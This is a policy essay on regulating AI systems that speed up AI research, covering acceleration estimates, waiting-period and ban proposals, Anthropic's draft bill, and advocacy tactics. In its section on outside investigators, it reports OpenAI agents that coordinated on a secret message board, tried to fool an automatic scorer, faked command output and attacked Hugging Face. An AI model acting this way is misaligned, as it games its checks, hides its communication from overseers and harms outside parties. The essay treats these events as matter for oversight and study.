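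Each new model could speed up work on the next. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build its next model, and each model cuts the time needed for the following one by 30%. The first five models would take about 33 months and the next five less than six. A shortage of chips or good ideas might prevent this. If nothing did, safety staff would have only weeks to study each model, just when the models were becoming most capable.

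A rule against AI that builds AI is also a rule on a handful of companies. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen needs access to the model, and often DNA from a supplier, so officials can check the customer and the supplier. A developer that wants faster research already has the model and the chips, so officials have no such checks to make. They have to regulate how the developer works, including which models its staff may use for research and how closely people must supervise those models.

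### How much research AI does now

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the company's training compute had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although human researchers were still in control.

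The figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Many of the tests also have clear right answers, so they may be a poor guide to research where nobody knows what a good result would look like.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. They may have been too optimistic, but their answers are compatible with METR's estimate. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast.

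Much of the evidence of acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released, including three that it finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. Officials who relied on public releases could therefore miss the acceleration.

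Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The risk of helping other developers go faster is a good reason not to publish the details, but not a good reason to withhold them from a government evaluator who would keep them secret.

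METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have described their own progress, but their statements are not measurements. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

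Small differences in measurement would matter if a law applied above a fixed number. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in a private version that it had passed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. If a law required extra precautions at 2, Anthropic could have cited the 1.97 to avoid them.

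Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed this threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Four proposals

The table starts with the weakest proposal and ends with the strongest. None was law in early December 2026.

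| Proposal | When it would apply | What developers would have to do | Who would enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | When a developer works with federal testers | Provide figures on AI-driven research when asked | CAISI | Introduced in the House |
| Amodei's outline | Before training, and when a frontier model is finished | Assess the risks, then perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to build its successor | A government agency or authorised testers | Essay of 30 November, not a bill |
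| SAFE AI Act | When officials set a limit | Keep the growth of capabilities or inputs within the limit, with human oversight | Commerce Department | Outline released on 19 November, not yet introduced as a bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At once for advanced AI, and permanently for superintelligence | Stop | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in both chambers in September |

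Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, wrote the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, the bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research and test models for this ability before release. CAISI could also ask developers to estimate how much work their AI systems complete without human review.

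That estimate could be very useful. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. This is much less worrying if people check all of the code than if they check a tenth of it.

But CAISI would make these requests under voluntary testing agreements with developers. A developer could avoid the requests by not signing, and the sponsors' summary does not mention a penalty for refusing to answer. Tests before release also come late, since the developer may already have used the model in its research for months. ARI (2026) proposes a stricter duty that would require covered developers to file confidential quarterly reports and report important changes within four business days.

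Under Amodei's outline, developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it in-house, and an agency or authorised outside testers could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop the training of models above certain capability thresholds if safeguards had not kept up, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The waiting period is his main measure against self-improvement, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

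Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise not to use a new frontier model during that time for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety work is exempt. An evaluator could check much of this from records of who used the model and for which project, but the aim of a project is harder to check. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a researcher could honestly give either safety or capability as the aim.

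### A 75-day wait

If a law required developers to wait 75 days before using a new model to help build the next one, a developer that finished a model on 1 March could not use it that way until 15 May.

| Activity between 1 March and 15 May | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The new model writes code or designs experiments for its successor | No |
| The new model produces training data for its successor | No |
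| Staff work on the successor with help from the previous model | Yes |
| Staff and outside evaluators study the new model | Yes |
| The new model helps with safety research | Yes, if the law copies Anthropic's exemption |
| Customers use the new model | Yes, if it has passed any tests required for release |

The 75-day wait delays the successor by less than 75 days because work on it continues during the wait. Suppose the successor needs 180 days of work at the pace the previous model allows, and the new model would double that pace. Without the wait, the developer would finish in 90 days, on 30 May. With the wait, it does 75 days' worth of work by 15 May and the remaining 105 days' worth in about 53 days, so it finishes on 7 July, 38 days later.

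More generally, if the new model multiplies the pace of research by s, the wait delays the successor by

75 × (1 − 1/s) days,

as long as the successor needs more than 75 days of work at the old pace. The delay is only seven days if the new model speeds up research by 10%, but 68 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore costs developers little while AI contributes little, and slows them most when self-improvement is fastest. This is a real advantage over a fixed pause. But Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the successor by only a week if the new model doubled the pace.

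A developer could evade the rule by delaying the date it calls the model finished. It could use a nearly complete version for research all spring and finish training in May, and the period set by the rule would begin only then. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, or pay a contractor to do the research if the law covered only its own staff.

Legislators could counter the first trick by starting the waiting period as soon as any version did better on research tests than the developer's earlier models. They would then face the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about rules on models, because developers constantly make small improvements and each might start a new waiting period. Evaluators inside the company would help, since they could see which models were running and ask staff what each was for.

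Another difficulty is that if the developer sells the model from 1 April, a competitor could use it to help build its own model six weeks before the developer is allowed to. The law would have to ban everyone from using the model for this purpose until 15 May, and the developer would have to watch for customers who broke the ban. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to keep new models to themselves until the wait was over.

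### Limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would give officials a broader power to limit the growth of AI capabilities or the inputs that produce them. It would also let them require human oversight of the work. Rep. Jacobs's office says violations would carry civil penalties.

The act's emergency powers are poorly suited to self-improvement because they require a "serious and immediate danger". If a company's research speeds up by 5% a month, its pace doubles in a little over 14 months, but there may never be a day that looks like an emergency. The power to limit growth would let officials act before an emergency.

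To limit the growth of capabilities, officials would need an agreed way to measure it. If they allowed Anthropic to improve its models at up to 1.5 times the pace before October 2025, the company would exceed that limit under METR's main estimate of 1.9, but not under the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers' models. Officials would have to choose the tests and the method in advance, which would give developers a reason to do badly on those tests.

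Inputs, which would presumably include computing power, are easier to count. But METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a limit on training compute alone might have missed it. Officials would also have to count the chips that run AI researchers and their experiments, perhaps with the hardware checks described earlier.

Human oversight can become a formality if AI systems do more work than people can follow. If AI agents ran 10,000 experiments a day and 50 employees split the job of approving them, each employee would have 2.4 minutes per experiment in an eight-hour day. A useful rule would have to limit the number of experiments per reviewer or require close review of only the most important ones.

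These would be large powers for officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's plan does not address who would supervise the regulator, Freedom Bunker reports. He also fears that the leading developers would write the rules to keep others out. That concern is weaker for a waiting period for frontier models, which mainly slows the leaders. His objection about supervision applies even more strongly to an open-ended power to limit progress, which officials could abuse in the ways the Cato Institute feared after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

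### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently forbid anyone to develop or release superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of leading developers support the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

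Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, describe superintelligence differently in two documents. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their announcement of the bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

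The difference could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a regulator tests a model in 100 fields, and it does better than people in 40, equally well in 30 and worse in 30. It matches or exceeds people in 70 fields, which is surely a broad range, but exceeds them in fewer than half. The regulator would also have to choose between comparing the model with an average adult and with a leading expert. Many existing models might be illegal under the first comparison but not the second.

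Both versions also cover AI that is capable of disempowering humanity. Regulators could not test for this directly, so they would have to judge it from narrower tests, such as whether the model can copy itself to other computers or hide what it is doing. A model might conceal those abilities.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the definition differently again. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These are easier to test, but METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's models already meet the first, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face met the second. If a single criterion were enough, the permanent ban would cover models that developers use today.

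Casar says the bill would immediately stop "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This could mean only AI improving itself with no human involvement, or it could mean any research task that an AI system takes over from a person. A regulator could apply the first meaning fairly easily, but a developer could avoid it by having an employee press a button once a week. The second meaning might forbid coding tools that engineers have used for years.

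These doubts matter because the penalties are severe. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the bill calls the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Courts would probably hesitate to impose such a penalty for exceeding a limit that nobody could identify in advance.

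The bill is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, also plans a narrower bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring.

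### Would slowing down make people safer?

The main argument for a slowdown is that it gives people time to prepare. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes ways to use that time, such as aligning AI systems better and tightening security at biology laboratories.

Anthropic put off the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company has not said how many of these issues were serious, but so many fixes suggest there was plenty of useful work to do. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay, whereas the summer's pauses followed accidents.

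Some critics think the proposed waits are far too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reports. Häggström imagines that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six of 75 days to almost 15 months. The real delay would be somewhat shorter in both cases, as the earlier example showed.

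A slowdown could also let developers in other countries take the lead. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay of 38 days per model would use up a six-month lead after five models.

One reply is that Chinese developers learn a lot by imitating American models, so they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. Another is that the United States could deny them chips, and Amodei supports the three export measures in the defence bill. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the government could manage this risk. A further reply is that a lead is worth little if the American developer loses control of its own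 model.

The argument about rivals becomes much stronger if a Chinese developer can also use AI to make its research several times as fast. At ten times the normal pace, 38 days of research equals more than a year of ordinary work, so a six-month lead could disappear during a single wait. An American law could let officials shorten the wait if they had good evidence that this was about to happen, but companies would lobby for shorter waits on weak evidence. The only lasting solution would be for China to adopt a similar limit.

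Supporters of a ban think that approaching an unknown danger more slowly is still reckless. Häggström compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams.

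This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on testing models, but it also applies to a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a regulator would have to recognise a superintelligent model before the developer finished building it. The bill's temporary pause would avoid much of the problem by stopping advanced development in general. MIRI's proposed cap on training compute would too, because inspectors could enforce it without predicting what a model could do. Both would prevent useful models as well as dangerous ones.

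Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate objections, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he would, better inspections and a treaty with China could change his mind. If not, the disagreement is about whether developers can learn to build such systems safely at all, which no inspection regime would settle.

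## Working with developers or pressing for restraint

People who want AI developers to take fewer risks also disagree about tactics. Some work with the developers by advising or auditing them, joining their staff, or negotiating the text of bills with them. Others pressure them through campaigns, lawsuits, boycotts, protests, public resignations and election spending.

People who work with developers gain information and influence but lose some independence. An evaluator inside a company can read test logs that no outsider will see, but needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. A protester doesn't depend on the company, but may know only what it has chosen to publish.

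The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain (voice), and complaints carry more weight if the person might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 safety researchers object to a risky release. If 30 of the objectors resign, the share of researchers who object falls from 40% to 14% (10 of the remaining 70).

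Staying can also make critics ineffective. Hirschman discusses US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them. But people who leave an AI developer may start another one, as Dario Amodei and several colleagues did when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra competitor usually makes the race more dangerous.

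### Anthropic's draft bill

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer gets access to policymakers in Washington, which it can use to push for strong safety policy. A draft federal bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026 shows what Anthropic asked for once it had that access. The company had been showing the draft privately to a few congressional offices.

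The draft bill grew out of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require covered developers to publish safety plans, check their models for serious dangers, report major incidents and undergo regular outside evaluation.

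According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic (over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

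The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce restrict a model after making its own written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports. The table compares that version with Anthropic's two documents.

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for outside evaluators | Officials, through standards and perhaps licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Officials, through licences |
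| How the government could stop a model | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | Commerce must win a court order | Commerce can act on its own finding |
| Whether officials could add detailed rules later | Yes, with safeguards against abuse | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Which state laws it would override | A few, and only if the federal law is strong | Those on disclosure, evaluation, incident reports and suspending models | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

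Anthropic mostly chose the weaker options from its own list. In June it had said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft does not meet that condition, but it would override most of SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that, without licences, outside auditors would compete to offer developers the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. If four of five evaluators would report that a model was dangerous, a developer that can choose its evaluator will hire the fifth. The June framework suggested assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would give this model an 80% chance of being reported as dangerous.

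Blocking a model would be difficult too. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In the earlier example of a 19-day suspension, the judge would have to consider the $950 million cost of the suspension but not the $1 billion of expected harm from leaving the model alone. A judge would probably weigh both, but the bill's wording would favor the developer.

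The Hugging Face attack would have been a hard case. The $1 billion threshold applies to the risk, so Commerce would not have had to wait for that much damage. But the attack had ended about six days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and Commerce would have had to show that another, much worse attack was imminent.

Calvin also argues that the draft would leave people less protected than they are now, because it would take away state courts' power to suspend a model that threatened a catastrophe. He and Bullock largely agreed about the bill's weaknesses, but Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes both at length.

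There is a respectable argument for limiting the government's power. Bullock notes that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president with them. Anthropic had also lost two models to an unexplained export order in June. But Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill would leave export controls in place. The bill would therefore restrict a new power that a judge would supervise, while keeping the one that officials had used against Anthropic with very little supervision.

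### What Anthropic's involvement gained and cost

Anthropic's knowledge of how developers work improved parts of the bill. A court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which a release licence cannot do. Developers would have to report when a model escaped its test environment and got into outside systems, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack even though nobody died. Bullock also thought the draft's rules on auditors' access were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

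Anthropic's proposals also go further than OpenAI's. OpenAI proposed the framework described earlier, in which government testers could evaluate a model but not block it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls Anthropic's June framework "sharply different" on this point. Anthropic also broke with other technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would require outside evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

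The drawback is that a company's draft can lower what legislators think they can get. If the developer best known for safety proposes court orders, a legislator who wants licensing looks extreme. Hashim feared that passing Anthropic's bill would use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent stronger laws later.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about this kind of influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

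| How industry influences policy | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are opinions from a small group, and they do not show how much any law changed. But they fit Anthropic's draft well. A bill sets the agenda for the legislators who edit it, and they may never think to ask for something its author left out.

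Cimino responded to critics on 18 October, two days after the leak. He said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and propose rules against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). David Sacks criticized the company from the other side, saying the lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. This seems unlikely if the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending tests.

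Cimino defended the court order by comparing it to workplace safety law, under which officials ask a judge to stop an imminent danger. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replies that workplace accidents are limited in scale but losing control of an AI system might be irreversible, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that an agency or authorised testers be able to block models. Nobody can prove the criticism changed his mind, but the earlier private meetings had produced the weaker version.

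### What outside investigators saw at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how its agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Neither organisation took payment. Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

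OpenAI had disclosed in early August that the agents used a secret message board, and the investigators later explained in much more detail what the agents were trying to do. Within about four hours of the first message, agents had found a way to generate the answer to any task in the hacking test. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would disqualify them if it detected cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the output of a command, though only in obvious trial runs. METR found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, and that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

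The findings are useful to anyone who runs such tests, because they suggest that developers should watch closely how agents react to impossible tasks and strict scoring. OpenAI also used them in its own report. Outsiders who could only protest or sue could not have discovered this in August.

But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and were still inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The investigators could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff had restarted the tests on 7 July after a serious warning.

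They also could not query the unreleased model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. To get through the transcripts in time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI system analysing a transcript failed to mention an agent's plainly malicious action, though METR had no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate.

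OpenAI could remove material from METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, before publication. METR says that, apart from cases the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. In the forum discussion, one reader argued that the report was not truly independent because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first two days proved too short. Both points are fair, since OpenAI was more open than it had to be but could have been much less open if it had disliked the early findings.

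Investigators would be in a stronger position if the law guaranteed them access. Anthropic's June framework would let evaluators ask about safeguards and publish almost anything except confidential information. METR has called for developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. US plane crash investigations offer a model, because the National Transportation Safety Board does not need the airline's permission.

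### Elections and resignations

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but campaigners for AI safety can claim only a little of the credit. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

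Companies spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into political groups and then withdrew $25 million, which thezvi takes as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing. But Meta may have had other reasons for withdrawing the money. Spending is also weak evidence of influence when most voters already agree with one side.

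The election has not restrained any developer yet. Until the new Congress meets, state laws may give campaigners more leverage. Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each new state law strengthens safety advocates' position in federal negotiations, because the industry then has more to gain from a deal.

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, and people tend to believe a warning more readily when the person giving it has given up money to do so. But Wiblin's judgement is an informed guess, and the resignation came so soon after the attack that nobody can separate their effects.

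Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier resignation from OpenAI, in 2024, had a clearer result. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and let former employees keep their shares. This changed what former employees could say about safety, but not how OpenAI tested its models.

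### Protests and radical groups

Protests have a weaker record of changing what developers do. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that it stop racing to build more powerful AI, but the company did not stop. A month earlier, 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

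Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of US data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes. Most of the residents involved were worried about electricity, water and noise rather than dangerous models. Such campaigns can limit computing power, but they slow careful developers as much as careless ones, and developers may simply build in another county.

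Some campaigners argue that a radical group helps moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, a total of 2,772 people read about a moderate group and a second group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the first group more when the second was radical, although the first group's description stayed the same. The effect came from the radical group's tactics, such as damaging property, rather than its aims.

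Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, but this does not prove that the protest caused the change.

AI campaigners have reason to be cautious about these results. The experiments measured support for a moderate group, not for the movement or for a law. In six other experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. The finding about aims also counts against the popular argument that the Sanders bill to ban superintelligence makes licensing look moderate. The bill might still help licensing in Congress, where legislators bargain between proposals, but the experiments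 did not test that. The public may also be unable to tell AI safety groups apart, so violence by one could discredit them all.

### Boycotts and shareholder votes

Customers can punish a developer by leaving. If a million people cancelled subscriptions costing $20 a month, the developer would lose $240 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its rate for the first half of 2026. And many of those customers would move to a rival in the same race.

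*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares with using them to vote when companies harm outsiders. In their model, voting leads to the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people. Selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal, because otherwise less scrupulous investors buy the shares at a small discount. If most investors are completely selfish, selling and boycotts work better than voting, though usually not well enough.

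The example of developers A and B shows why voting is powerful in the model. Suppose both are going fast and A's shareholders vote on whether A should become careful. A's profit would fall by $2 billion, so someone who owned a millionth of A would lose $2,000. The rest of the world, including A's other shareholders and B, would gain about $8 billion in total. Most people would probably give up $2,000 for that, even if they cared about strangers only a little.

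Real shareholders have less power than those in the model. A founder who owned a fifth of A would lose $400 million and might vote differently. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes. Shareholders also can't vote on dangers they don't know about, such as the warnings OpenAI received in early July. The model therefore supports investor engagement only where ordinary shareholders have real voting power and companies disclose their risks.

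### Which approach suits which problem

Engagement works best when a developer wants to be careful but does not know how. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and outside researchers helped it understand why they did. Engagement also helps officials, who would otherwise have to write rules about systems they have never seen. If a safety researcher leaves a developer, their replacement may notice fewer problems.

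Pressure makes sense when a developer understands a risk but takes it anyway because others will bear most of the harm. Developers A and B already know that going fast is dangerous, so more advice would not slow either of them down. Voters, courts and customers can change what the two developers stand to gain.

Together, the two approaches can also make developers careful when neither would alone. Going fast is worth up to an extra $3 billion to A or B. If campaigners make a scandal likely enough to reduce that gain by $2 billion, each developer still has a reason to go fast when its rival is careful. But if evaluators also develop quicker safety tests, which halve the advantage of going fast to $1.5 billion, the threatened loss of $2 billion is enough to make both developers careful. Quicker tests alone would not be enough.

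Working with developers and pressing for restraint should usually be jobs for different organisations. A group that sued OpenAI would not get the company's transcripts, and a group that relied on OpenAI for access might hesitate to sue. The response to Anthropic's draft bill shows how this division of labour can work even when nobody plans it. Bullock gave the company credit and listed specific faults, Calvin made those faults embarrassing, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill.

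This only worked because someone leaked the draft, since outside critics could not object to the text while it was private. The problem is not limited to Anthropic, since Semafor reported that developers and advocacy groups were both commenting on a Senate draft the public had not seen. Legislators could help by publishing any bill text a company gives them, and evaluators by publishing the terms of their access before they start work. Advocacy groups that join private talks could also tell outside allies which concessions they will not accept, so someone is free to object if the talks go badly.
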